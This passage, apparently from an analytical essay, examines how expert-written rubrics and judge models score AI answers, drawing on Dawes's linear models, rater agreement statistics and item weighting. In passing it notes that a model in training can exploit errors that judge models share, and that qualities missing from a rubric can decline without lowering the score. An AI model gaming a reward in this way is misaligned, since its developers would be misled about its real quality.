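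That decision used no records of actual shootings. The formula applied the same standard to every bullet, and its accuracy depended entirely on the experts' ratings. The choice of weights could do little harm, because all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any weighting would have chosen one of those eight.

An expert-written rubric can provide the same kind of gain. It removes day-to-day variation in how one grader combines the items, as well as differences between graders in how they combine them. Removing the differences between graders is probably the larger gain when many people or programs apply the rubric. But consistency does not show that the rubric's weights are right. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula fitted to their judgments will repeat it. In the lens model,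 consistency raises Rs without changing G, and if G were negative, raising Rs would make the predictions worse. Calculating G requires outcome data.

The gain also covers only cases judged by the same rule. HealthBench applies one rubric to all answers to a question, but nearly every conversation has its own rubric. A score of 0.6 on one question and 0.7 on another therefore come from different items and weights, much like the scores of two candidates in Yu and Kuncel's inconsistent simulation. This does little harm when a developer ranks several answers to one question, but it makes comparisons across questions less reliable.

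All of these studies also gave the formula fixed numbers, such as grade averages, financial ratios or ratings already on file. In an AI rubric, however, the judge model may mark the same answer differently on a second reading. Random marking errors multiply the rule's accuracy by the square root of the correlation between two rounds of marking. If that correlation were 0.49, the accuracy of 0.54 in the worked example would fall to 0.38, the same as the inconsistent expert achieved without a formula.

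## Choosing the items from expert knowledge or from data

The random formulas in Dawes's data sets could do well because someone had already picked the items and decided which way each one counted. Dawes writes that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it," and compares them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than weaker players but know which ones to look at. If he is right, the item list is the part of a rubric that least needs outcome data.

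### Biopsies and survival

Dawes's main evidence is a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. All the patients died, and the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. Some of the correlations had the wrong sign. But a regression on the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival time.

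The doctors evidently saw something useful but lost it when they formed an overall view. The study is weaker evidence that they knew what the features meant, because the regression set each feature's weight, including its direction, from the survival times. The closest thing to a rubric would be a plain sum of the features, each counted in the direction the doctors expected, but Dawes does not report how well that sum would have done.

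The doctors' list was also limited to what a biopsy can show. Colby, Hoppe and Warnke (1982), in *Hodgkins-Disease*, assessed many biopsy and clinical features in 659 patients at Stanford. Several biopsy features individually correlated with relapse-free survival. In a combined analysis, age, stage and treatment mattered more, and only three biopsy features remained significant: the number of lymphocytes, the number of fibroblasts and the amount of scarring. A list of biopsy features alone would have left out age, stage and treatment, and included items that added little.

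*Hasenclever Index for Hodgkin's Disease*, from the European Society for Medical Oncology, describes a later prognostic score for the disease in which outcome data played a larger part. Its developers selected seven factors with similar independent effects on prognosis, including low albumin, low haemoglobin and male sex. The score is the number of these factors that a patient has at diagnosis. Dawes would have experts choose the items and a formula set the weights, but here the data helped to choose the items, which could then be weighted equally. Neither Hodgkin's study compares a doctor's own short list with a statistical one, so both are indirect evidence on how well doctors choose.

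### Rules from experts and rules from cases

More direct comparisons come from work on expert systems, computer programs that store specialists' knowledge as rules. In an early one, *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples* (1980), Michalski and Chilausky compared rules that plant pathologists had described for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that a program had worked out from diagnosed cases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues explained the system and its results in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983).

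The expert rules work much like rubrics. The rule for powdery mildew gives 80 per cent of its weight to three main signs: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. The other 20 per cent goes to two supporting signs, low rainfall and a normal or higher temperature. A plant with all three main signs and one of the supporting signs scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The same plant scores 0.79 under the rule for downy mildew, so the program lists powdery mildew first. If the mildew were on the lower surface instead, powdery mildew would fall to about 0.6 and downy mildew would rise to 0.9.

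The researchers obtained the other set of rules by giving the program a few hundred diagnoses made by plant pathologists. They tested both sets on 340 cases. The top-ranked disease was correct in 71.8 per cent of cases with the expert rules and 97.6 per cent with the induced rules. The gap narrows to 96.9 per cent against 100 per cent if the correct disease can appear anywhere among the program's suggestions. With the expert rules, the program usually suggested the right disease but often failed to rank it above similar ones.

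Both sets of rules used the same 41 descriptions of the plant and its surroundings, selected by a team that included a professor of plant pathology, so the result does not show that the experts chose the wrong items. The program learned from cases labeled with pathologists' diagnoses rather than later outcomes. The comparison was therefore between induced rules that reflected how pathologists diagnosed plants and expert rules based on how they said they did it.

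Oddly, one of the two ways to qualify as purple seed stain under the induced rules did not involve the colour purple. It required normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. These conditions may be enough to separate the disease from the others in the data, but they could easily mislead a grower whose plants have a disease the data did not cover.

Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that the soybean program had also received prior knowledge from experts. In their own experiment, business students graded about 100 imaginary lecturers on four fixed attributes, such as teaching method and attitude towards students. The students then wrote rules to reproduce their grades. Only 14 of the 39 graders completed the rules to their own satisfaction.

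For each of the 14 students, the researchers fitted several models to 70 per cent of the grades and tested them on the rest. The average squared error was 0.32 for neural networks, 0.53 for regression and 1.27 for the students' written rules. The networks beat the written rules for every student. The written rules were also less accurate than giving every lecturer the average grade, which would have produced an average squared error of about 0.98 (the grades had a standard deviation of 0.99).

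All the methods used the same four attributes, so the choice of items cannot explain the gap. The students couldn't explain how they combined the attributes, which fits Dawes's view. But the students were not experts, the lecturers were hypothetical, and nobody revised the rules after the first draft, as developers of a real expert system would.

A commercial system did much better. Ben-David and Frank, in *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models versus "Hand Crafted" Expert Systems*, compared an Israeli financial institution's hand-built credit-scoring program with 36 kinds of learned model on 390 loan cases. The program chose the correct one of ten grades in 43.3 per cent of cases. Twenty models scored higher, up to 48.7 per cent, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On a measure that discounts lucky guesses, only two models scored higher, again not significantly. When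 the researchers treated the grades as numbers and measured the size of the errors, seven models were significantly better than the program.

With only 390 cases, the study could have missed a real difference of a few percentage points. A rule using a single fact about each applicant was right 46.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the whole program. Ben-David and Frank infer that very few of the recorded facts affected the result, so most of the available items may have been unnecessary, even though the experts' system was competitive.

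Developers can also combine the two approaches. *An Experimental Evaluation of Integrating Machine Learning with Knowledge Acquisition* reports that doing so improved accuracy and reduced development time.

### Missing, useless and reversed items

An item list can leave out something that matters, include something that does not, or count an item in the wrong direction. To see how much each mistake can weaken a prediction, suppose that four uncorrelated items on a common scale each correlate 0.4 with the outcome. The correlation of their weighted total with the outcome is 0.4 times the sum of the weights, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

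| Rule | Calculation | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.6 ÷ √4 | 0.80 |
| Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 4.0 ÷ √30 | 0.73 |
| Equal weights, plus a useless fifth item | 1.6 ÷ √5 | 0.72 |
| Equal weights, with one item missing | 1.2 ÷ √3 | 0.69 |
| Weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 | 5.2 ÷ √103 | 0.51 |
| Equal weights, with one item reversed | 0.8 ÷ √4 | 0.40 |

Equal weights are the best possible here because the items are equally useful. Giving one item ten times the weight of the others is a serious mistake, but reversing one item is worse, because it loses its own contribution and also cancels that of a correct item. The damage is smaller if the items overlap. If every pair correlated 0.3, equal weights would reach 0.58, and reversing one item would lower that to 0.40. Reversing an item that hardly matters would also do little damage.

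Outcome data can reveal a reversed item most directly, because cases with more of it will do worse when the rule predicts they will do better. This check can mislead when, for example, a treatment looks harmful because doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. Finding a useless item takes more data, because weak and useless items look much the same in a small sample.

A missing item is the hardest problem to find. Predictions may be poor because the list is incomplete or because the outcome is hard to predict, and no analysis can identify an item that nobody recorded. Colby and colleagues could discover that age and stage were important because they had data on both. A clearly positive C in the lens model is another clue that an item is missing, since the experts may be noticing something that is not on the list.

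Some expert-written rules contain reversed items. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, reported Marion Edwards's comparison of the soybean rules with two later copies of the data. The expert rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall. In the public copy, all ten plants with the disease had grown in above-normal rainfall. In the copy that Michalski supplied, ten of the 17 had, and only one had grown in below-normal rainfall.

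For a leaf disease, the expert rule required normal or higher rainfall and the induced rule required normal or lower. The two copies of the data also differed, so Edwards could not tell whether the expert or the data was wrong. Neither copy matches the data used in the original experiment, so the reversed items may not explain why the expert rules did worse in that experiment.

The data also had a reversed item. The public copy listed 144 plants as having fallen over despite normal stems, and Edwards suspected that someone had swapped "yes" and "no" for the whole column. After she corrected this and some smaller contradictions, the average identification rate rose only from 82.9 to 83.0 per cent. But the rule for brown stem rot, the only one that used the item, produced 73 fewer false identifications. Outcome data can expose a reversed item only if the item is recorded correctly in the data.

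Wording alone can reverse the effect of a rubric item. Applying the drafting model's weight of −1 to one of Gunjal and colleagues' positively phrased pitfalls would have taken points from answers that avoided the mistake. A careful reader could catch this error without outcome data. An item that sounds right to every expert but is associated with worse results is much harder to catch, and a panel rating the items would probably approve it. A missing item causes a further problem in training, because the quality it would have covered can decline without lowering the score.

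### Items written by experts and by language models

Language models can write some of the items that experts write, but they miss many. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own items for 1,500 cases from HealthBench and RubricBench, another benchmark with expert-written items. Two other models then checked how many of the experts' items it had covered. When it wrote a plain list, one checker put the coverage at 52 per cent and the other at 42 per cent. When it first divided the question into broad topics and then into smaller ones, the figures rose to 57 and 44 per cent. The two checkers differed by more than the better method improved coverage, so the exact coverage is uncertain.

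Low coverage need not make a rubric less useful for training. Gunjal and colleagues trained versions of a model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, each version with a different set of rubric items, and tested them on 1,000 other prompts. The version trained on physicians' items scored 34.8 per cent. The version trained on items that a language model wrote with access to a reference answer scored 35.9 per cent, and the version trained on items written without one scored 32.0 per cent. The small lead of the items written with a reference answer is best treated as a tie, although the test uses physicians' items and so should have favoured the version trained on them.

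The reference answers supplied much of the expert knowledge, so the language models did not replace experts here. A fixed list of general items, such as whether an answer is concise, also did worse than items written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the general list missing specific requirements and common mistakes.

Qian and colleagues also trained a small model with items from several sources, and here the source made little difference. The untrained model scored 38.1 per cent on HealthBench when allowed to reason before answering. After training it scored 38.3 per cent with items labelled as expert-provided, 38.1 with items from a simple prompt and 38.9 with items from the researchers' own method. The items labelled as expert-provided came from OpenRubrics, a data set introduced in a paper about generating synthetic rubrics, so it is not clear that experts wrote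 them.

In a separate test, Qian and colleagues used 750 pairs of answers with a recorded preference to check whether sensible-sounding items also work. Telling the writing model to produce items that separate good answers from bad ones, and that different judge models would mark the same way, raised agreement with the preferences only from 48.1 to 48.4 per cent. Choosing items by how they behaved on six sample answers raised it to 49.0 per cent, but about 18 per cent of the chosen items failed a check that they made sense for the task. Applying that check first and then choosing by behaviour gave 49.9 per cent. Tossing a coin would give about 50 per cent, so none of these gains is impressive.

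The test also used a measure that cannot detect reversed items. Qian and colleagues call an item discriminating if its marks vary between answers, so an item that consistently rewards the worse answer also counts as discriminating.

They then kept the items and marks fixed and changed only how they combined the marks. They compared a weighted list, a total calculated through a hierarchy of topics, and versions of both with different weights. With one judge model, agreement with the preferences ranged from 72.2 to 73.2 per cent, and the simple weighted list did best. With the other, it ranged from 71.3 to 73.3 per cent, and the list with the alternative weights led by 0.27 points. No method was consistently better than the simple list, and Qian and colleagues conclude that a rubric's effectiveness depends more on the design of its items than on how the marks are combined.

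The comparison of totals is not enough to establish this, since the changes to the items in the 750-pair test also moved agreement by less than two points. Their complete method for writing items provides stronger support. It beat a single-prompt rubric by about four to seven points on five of six sets of preference data and lost by 0.6 points on the other. But that method changes several things at once, and the gains could come partly from items that match the tastes of the people who chose the preferred answers.

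## Scoring the items with human raters and judge models

A well-chosen item is useless if the marks on it are close to random. Psychologists define the reliability of marks as the correlation between two rounds of marking. Random errors multiply validity by the square root of reliability, as in the earlier example of a judge model that marks inconsistently. Statisticians call this the attenuation formula.

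An item that would correlate 0.4 with the outcome if everyone marked it perfectly correlates only 0.28 at a reliability of 0.5. The table uses the formula to show how well the total of the four equally useful, equally weighted items in the earlier example predicts the outcome.

| Reliability of each item | Unrelated items | Items that correlate 0.3 with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
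| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

When the items are unrelated, the total loses as much to random rating error as each item does. When they overlap, the total loses less, because adding the items reinforces what they share while the random errors partly cancel. The formula does not cover repeated errors. If a rater misreads an item the same way every time, the ratings are wrong even though they are perfectly reliable.

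### Items from a record and items that need judgment

An assessor can copy a person's age or number of prior convictions from a file, so two assessors should differ only through copying errors. For an item such as a patient's "lack of insight", or whether an answer "explains clearly", each assessor has to decide what qualifies.

Researchers usually report agreement on items as kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

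kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers gave the same verdict on 94.5 per cent of 200 rubric items. Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, would be about 69 per cent, so kappa is 0.255 ÷ 0.31, or 0.82.

Agreement was higher in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), where annotators checked whether an image caption supported, contradicted or left out a given detail. Even after several rounds of calibration, it was much lower in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), where experts rated people's conflict resolution and project management from their conversations.

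| What the raters marked | Kappa between human raters | Kappa between judge models and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Details in an image caption | 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.92 |
| Rubric items on exam answers | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 |
| Skills shown in a conversation | 0.45 to 0.64 | about the same |

If kappa roughly approximates reliability, one rater's marks keep about 97 per cent of an item's validity on the captions and between 67 and 80 per cent on the conversations. The raters, scales and materials all differ, so the kind of item may not explain the whole gap.

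In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three judge models looked for risky content in 1,200 medical answers, and they also agreed more on categories with explicit wording to look for. On those categories, such as dosages and urgency, agreement was between 0.53 and 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters. It was 0.31 for overconfident assertions and 0.19 for high-alert medication. The low agreement on high-alert medication is odd, because a list of drug names could make that category close to a record item.

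In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judge models mark the same 2,793 items on reports written by AI research tools. The models disagreed on 27.9 per cent of the items about critical analysis, but only 14 to 15 per cent of those about listing things or going into depth. Overall kappa was 0.53. Both models ranked the three tools the same way, but OpenAI's tool scored 0.62 with one judge model and 0.77 with the other. A reader who saw only one of those scores could not tell how much the choice of judge had affected it.

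### How often judge models agree with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports a median kappa of 0.78 between judge models and experts across ten studies. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 on 664 items, but two of its authors supplied the human marks.

Agreement is often lower on open-ended answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three recent judge models matched the majority of physicians on 70 to 80 per cent of HealthBench items. On university chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched the teaching assistants' marks on 78.0 per cent of items, or 80.7 per cent after seeing five marked examples. An older, much smaller model fine-tuned on human-graded answers had reached 86.8 per cent.

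A judge model's measured agreement with humans also depends on the human standard used. In one study in the healthcare review, a judge model agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 per cent of the time. Physicians often disagree with each other about HealthBench items, so a judge model that matches their majority on three items in four may have little room to improve.

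The errors are more worrying where judge models share them. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the models agreed more with one another than with the human marks on all seven sets of answers that human raters had marked on graded scales. On learners' essays, the three language models matched the human mark exactly 14 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a single human rater measured against the others. The models usually marked lower than people did. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, since the human raters used each benchmark's own guidelines and the models read rewritten rubrics.

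The same study included Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted marks. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong mark 96 per cent of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50 per cent of the time. Goldberg's panel of 29 psychologists did well because their individual lapses cancelled out. Using a panel of judge models does not remove errors that all the models make, and a model in training can learn to exploit those errors.

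Repeating the marking does not expose errors that a judge makes every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.983 between five runs of one judge model on coding answers, and in *Rubricon* (2026) GPT-5 mini agreed with itself on 97.2 per cent of items over eight runs. Using these figures in the attenuation formula would suggest that marking error barely weakens the marks' correlations with other measures.

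Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer wording brings judge models closer to people. They gave five judge models HealthBench items and two other sets of texts. Agreement among the models, measured by alpha, was only 0.375 on HealthBench. A language model then rewrote the items on which the five disagreed most, without seeing any human marks. On news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. Because the rewriting model had no information about which reading of an ambiguous item the experts had in mind, its changes could make the judges agree on the wrong one.

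Their preliminary checks also found an item marked the wrong way. Under one HealthBench item, an answer fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a test answer made up only of such questions, it correctly explained that the answer should fail, then recorded the item as met. A negatively phrased item can therefore be scored backwards even when both the item and the judge model's reasoning are sound.

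### Stated weights and effective weights

Imperfect marking also changes how much each item counts. Suppose a judge model marks an item as met in 90 per cent of the answers that truly meet it, and in 60 per cent of those that do not. Meeting the item then raises an answer's average mark by only 0.3. If the item is worth 5 points, meeting it adds 1.5 points on average. A 2-point item that the judge model marks as met in 95 per cent and 5 per cent of cases adds 1.8. In general,

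effective weight = stated weight × (average score of answers that meet the item − average score of answers that do not)

The gap in brackets is 1 when the marking is perfect. It shrinks when the judge model often marks wrongly or, on a continuous scale, gives scores close to the middle.

An item also has little influence on a ranking if nearly every answer gets the same mark. Scores on a 10-point item that 98 per cent of answers meet have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 2 points for a 4-point item that half of the answers meet. This may be right for a safety item, since the 10 points are meant to penalize the rare answer that fails.

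Regression on recorded outcomes estimates the weights from the actual marks, so an item that raters mark badly automatically gets less weight. A rubric writer sets the weights before anyone has marked the items.

### A test of unequal gaps

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured these gaps with two judge models, Mistral-7B and the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. They scored each item by how much more probable the judge made "Yes" than "No", on a logarithmic scale, so a confident mark produces a large number. In the PointRubric data set, which has correct marks for every item, Mistral's gaps averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so items with equal stated weights had very different effective weights.

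The obvious remedy is to rescale each item's scores so that all the gaps are equal. Fan and colleagues did this using the correct marks and measured how often the total put a whole group of answers in the right order. For the right order, they ranked the answers by the number of items each truly met, so equal weights were correct by construction. They repeated the test on RubricHub-6, which has 16 items and six answers per prompt, with language models supplying the marks treated as correct. The figures are percentages of groups in exactly the right order.

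| Scores added up | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.3 | 14.9 | 84.9 | 37.0 |
| Gaps made equal | 70.3 | 12.4 | 79.1 | 22.0 |
| Yes-or-no marks | 31.4 | 2.3 | 62.8 | 17.2 |
| Clipped scores | 77.2 | 16.1 | 85.4 | 42.1 |

Equalising the gaps made the ranking worse in every column. Stretching a small gap to the standard size also stretches the random error around it, so the items that the judge model marks least well add the most noise to the total. Yes-or-no marks did even worse, partly because they give many answers the same total and the test counts ties as mistakes.

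Unequal gaps can help or harm the ranking of answers. Suppose three items have gaps of 6, 1 and 1. If the better answer meets only the last two and the worse answer meets only the first, the worse answer wins by 6 points to 2. If the better answer meets the first item, the large gap widens its lead. With Mistral on PointRubric, the raw scores put 99.0 per cent of pairs in the right order when the unequal gaps favoured the better answer, and 86.4 per cent when they favoured the worse one.

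Fan and colleagues' own method limits how far any item can move the total. For each prompt, it splits all the scores into a low and a high cluster and clips every score to the range between the two medians. It needs no correct marks, and it did best in all four columns, though by less than two points in three of them. They also trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks. Its score on a separate writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores as the reward and to 52.2 with clipped ones, but another model awarded the benchmark scores.

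They then compared three sets of weights on a different part of PointRubric: the official weights (3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones), equal weights, and weights that a small network learned from answers with known rankings. This time the correct ranking came from applying the official weights to the correct marks, so a judge model that marked perfectly would have reproduced it exactly with those weights. Even so, across two judge models and five ways of combining scores, the official weights beat equal weights in four of the ten settings, lost in four and tied in two. The largest difference was 1.7 points, or about nine groups of answers.

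The learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings, usually by two points or less, and never did worse than the official ones. They could compensate for some of the judge model's tendencies, which the official weights don't account for. But the comparison measures only how well each set of weights recovers a known total from noisy marks. It used no outcome data, so it cannot show whether hard requirements should count three times as much as soft ones.

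### Items that overlap

Even perfectly marked items can have more or less influence than their weights suggest. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied indices that combine several statistics into one score for a country or university. In their example, a dean takes an equally weighted average of three measures of staff performance on a common scale, for publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration correlate 0.7 with each other and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlation with the average is 0.66 for teaching and for administration, and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching has nearly three times the influence of publications.

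Real indices show similar distortions. The 2009 Human Development Index weighted school enrolment at 11 per cent and national income at 33 per cent, yet the two had almost equal influence on countries' scores because all of the index's measures are strongly correlated. The Sustainable Society Index weighted "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" equally, but holding the first constant would have removed about two-thirds of the variation in the index, and holding the second constant about a tenth or less, because some of the index's parts are negatively correlated.

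*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a correction that uses only the correlations between items. For the dean, it keeps a weight of 1 for publications and lowers the other two weights to 0.59 each, so that all three items correlate equally with the total. But the correction can require negative weights. Paruolo and colleagues tried to match influence to stated importance in five indices, and could do so with only positive weights in just one. In the other four, at least one measure would have needed a negative weight, so countries or universities would have lost points for doing well on it.

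Rubrics contain overlaps of this kind, such as the two items on emergency help in HealthBench's haemophilia case. The physicians may have intended that instruction to count twice. Correcting for overlap would require collecting many answers to the same question to estimate the correlations between items, and someone would still have to decide how much the emergency instruction should count.

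## Weighting the items and when the exact numbers matter

Rubric writers argue about how many points an item like the emergency instruction deserves. In many rules the exact number hardly affects the result, because accuracy changes very slowly near the best set of weights. Researchers call this the flat maximum, and it explains why random and equal weights did so well in Dawes's data sets. It holds only under certain conditions, which rubrics do not always meet.

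### Why different weights give similar totals

Suppose two experts score cases on two uncorrelated items, X and Y, each scaled to have a variance of 1. One expert thinks Y matters twice as much as X and uses X + 2Y. The other thinks the opposite and uses 2X + Y. The covariance of the two totals, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Each total has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which gives 4/5, or 0.80. The experts' ratios of Y's weight to X's differ by a factor of four, yet their scores mostly agree.

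If the correlation between the items is r, the correlation between the two experts' totals becomes (4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r). It rises to 0.93 at r = 0.5, and falls to 0.50 at r = −0.5 and to zero at r = −0.8.

Dawes credits the statistician Wilks (1938) with first pointing out that different weighted sums of positively correlated items correlate highly with one another. Dawes lists Wainer (1976) among the later researchers who studied how little changing the weights affects the totals.

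A total's validity equals the validity of the best possible weighted sum of the same items multiplied by the correlation between the total and that sum. (In the lens model, the accuracy of a model of the judge is G × Re for the same reason.) A total that correlates 0.95 with the best sum is therefore only 5 per cent less valid.

Weights matter more when comparing individual cases. If the scores follow a bell curve, two sets of totals that correlate at 0.80 put about a fifth of all pairs of cases in opposite orders, and even at 0.95 they disagree on a tenth. Weights that reduce validity only slightly can still change which of two answers scores higher.

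### Equal weights against the best weights

Dawes gives a formula for how well an equally weighted sum predicts the outcome. For M items on a common scale, where r is the average correlation between pairs of items,

correlation with the outcome = sum of the item validities ÷ √(M + M(M − 1)r)

The numerator is the covariance of the sum with the outcome. The expression under the root is the variance of the sum, to which each of the M items contributes 1 and each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs contributes its correlation. If five items each have a validity of 0.3 and correlate 0.3 with each other, their sum has a validity of 1.5 ÷ √11, or 0.45. Ten such items would reach 0.49, and adding more could never raise it above 0.55, because each new item mostly repeats what the others have already measured.

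Equal weights are the best possible in that example. If the five validities are instead 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, their sum is the same, so equal weights still reach 0.45. The best weights now count the first item more than four times as much as the fourth and give the fifth almost no weight, but they reach only 0.49.

The same algebra explains why equal weights beat the random ones in Dawes's comparison. Averaging thousands of random formulas produces equal weights, and if each formula has some validity, the averaged formula predicts better than the individual formulas do on average. If the physicians who write rubrics differ in their weights mainly by chance, averaging their weights should help in the same way.

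### How far weights can stray

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) derives a lower bound on the correlation between an equally weighted total and a total with any other nonnegative weights. Each item has an average correlation with all the items, including its correlation of 1 with itself, and the bound is the smallest of these averages.

The proof starts by scaling both sets of weights to add up to 1. A weighted sum of items with variance 1 then has a variance of at most 1, so the correlation between two such sums is at least as large as their covariance. If the weights in one set are all equal, the covariance is a weighted average of the items' average correlations, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

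For five items that all correlate 0.8 with each other, the floor is (1 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 5, or 0.84, so the choice of weights can do little harm. At a correlation of 0.3 the floor is 0.44, which guarantees very little.

The actual worst case is milder than the floor, because the variances are usually well below 1. It occurs when one item gets all the weight, and the correlation with the equal-weight total is then 0.92 for the first set of items and 0.66 for the other. In the earlier example of five items with validities of 0.3, a rule that used only one item would have a validity of 0.3 instead of 0.45. Weights that differ by only a factor of two or three do much less harm.

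These results require every item to count in the right direction and to be on a common scale. Once the items all point the right way, they should not be negatively correlated with each other.

A crude formula can work if each item counts in the right direction. Dawes predicted couples' self-reported happiness by subtracting their rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking. Among 27 people in Oregon who kept records, the difference correlated 0.40 with happiness, although neither rate alone correlated significantly with it. The rule had no fitted weights, but it would have failed if it had added the two rates instead.

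### How many cases fitted weights need

Shrinkage can wipe out the gain from fitting weights, such as an improvement from 0.45 with equal weights to 0.49 with the best weights. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights do not beat equal weights on new cases until there are 15 or 20 cases per item. He cites three simulation studies and an analytical treatment by Einhorn and Hogarth (1975). The exact number, he adds, depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the items overlap.

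Browne's formula for shrinkage, applied to the five items with unequal validities, gives a similar figure. Weights estimated from 50 cases would have a validity of 0.43 on new cases, which is worse than equal weights, and weights from 200 cases would reach 0.48. The two methods do equally well at about 76 cases, or 15 per item. If the validities ran from 0.5 down to 0.1, the best weights would reach 0.59, and fitted weights would beat equal weights after only about 16 cases. If all five items were equally valid, fitted weights would not beat equal weights at any sample size.

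Dawes's data sets roughly follow the rule. Regression won with 78 cases per item and lost in the Illinois sample, which had only nine per item. The exception is the Oregon sample, where regression lost even though the half used for fitting had about 18 students for each of three items.

*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) found something similar when it combined 23 sets of AI scores, rather than test scores, for the quality of research papers. Fitted weights improved only slightly on a simple average, and in some rounds of testing on held-out papers they did much worse. Unlike the fitted weights, the average needed no expert scores.

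Collecting 15 cases per item isn't feasible for a rubric written for one question. For HealthBench's 48,562 items, the rule would require more than 700,000 recorded outcomes.

Fitted weights also go out of date. Hand studied 92,258 two-year personal loans from a British bank and compared a simple linear rule with a decision tree, both built from early customers. The tree began with fewer costly errors, but its lead faded as the mix of customers changed. The bank would have had to wait two years to learn which early customers repaid, and by then the tree's lead had nearly gone. Hand quotes a practitioner's advice for this situation: "don't make any variable dominant." Developers who collected outcomes for chatbot answers could face the same problem, because the models would have changed before the results came in.

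### Items that pull against each other

Weights start to matter when each option is better on a different item. Dawes describes two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants had scores of 500 to 800 and averages of 3.0 to 4.0, so the first applicant is ahead by 23 per cent of the test range and behind by 40 per cent of the grade range. The second applicant wins unless the test range gets more than 1.7 times the weight of the grade range, and the flat maximum doesn't help to choose between the two applicants.

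Choices like this become more common after someone has removed the clearly worse options. Suppose a rubric scores each of six summaries out of 10 for completeness and for conciseness.

| Summary | Completeness | Conciseness | Total, completeness doubled | Total, equal weights | Total, conciseness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 17 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 17 | 13 | 22 |
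| D | 5 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Across all six summaries, the totals with completeness doubled and the totals with conciseness doubled correlate at 0.89, and all three weightings put A, B and C on top. That high correlation comes almost entirely from including D, E and F, which we can reject without weights because B is better than each of them on both qualities. Among A, B and C, the same two totals correlate at −0.79, and each weighting puts a different summary first.

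The Denver police faced the same situation with the last eight bullets they were considering. The ballistics experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend on how far a bullet penetrates. Giving equal weight to those two ratings and stopping power therefore counted penetration about twice. The equal weights were not neutral, though the city may have wanted that emphasis on penetration.

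Completeness and conciseness are a realistic pair of items for AI rubrics. *FineSurE* (2024), a method for evaluating summaries, defines a complete summary as one that includes all the key facts of the text and a concise one as containing nothing else. A summary made up of exactly the key facts would get full marks for both, but in practice the two qualities often conflict. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) examined 13,348 pairs of documents and summaries, leaving out those with perfect or zero scores on both qualities. Among summaries that scored above a threshold on at least one quality, the correlation between the two scores became more negative as the threshold rose.

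Selection explains part of that pattern. Keeping only cases that score high on at least one of two measures creates a negative correlation even if the measures are unrelated, so the result does not prove that complete summaries have to be wordy. But a developer who chooses among a good model's better answers makes the same selection and faces the same trade-off. Near the best achievable scores, each additional point of completeness meant losing between 1 and 1.8 points of conciseness, depending on the scoring method.

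A rubric can also settle such a trade-off without anyone deciding it. If ten items ask for particular content and one asks for brevity, equal weights favour content by ten to one. The instructions to the judge model in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describe how writers can list what a good answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong, so most items reward adding something and few penalise it.

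### Items that should act as vetoes

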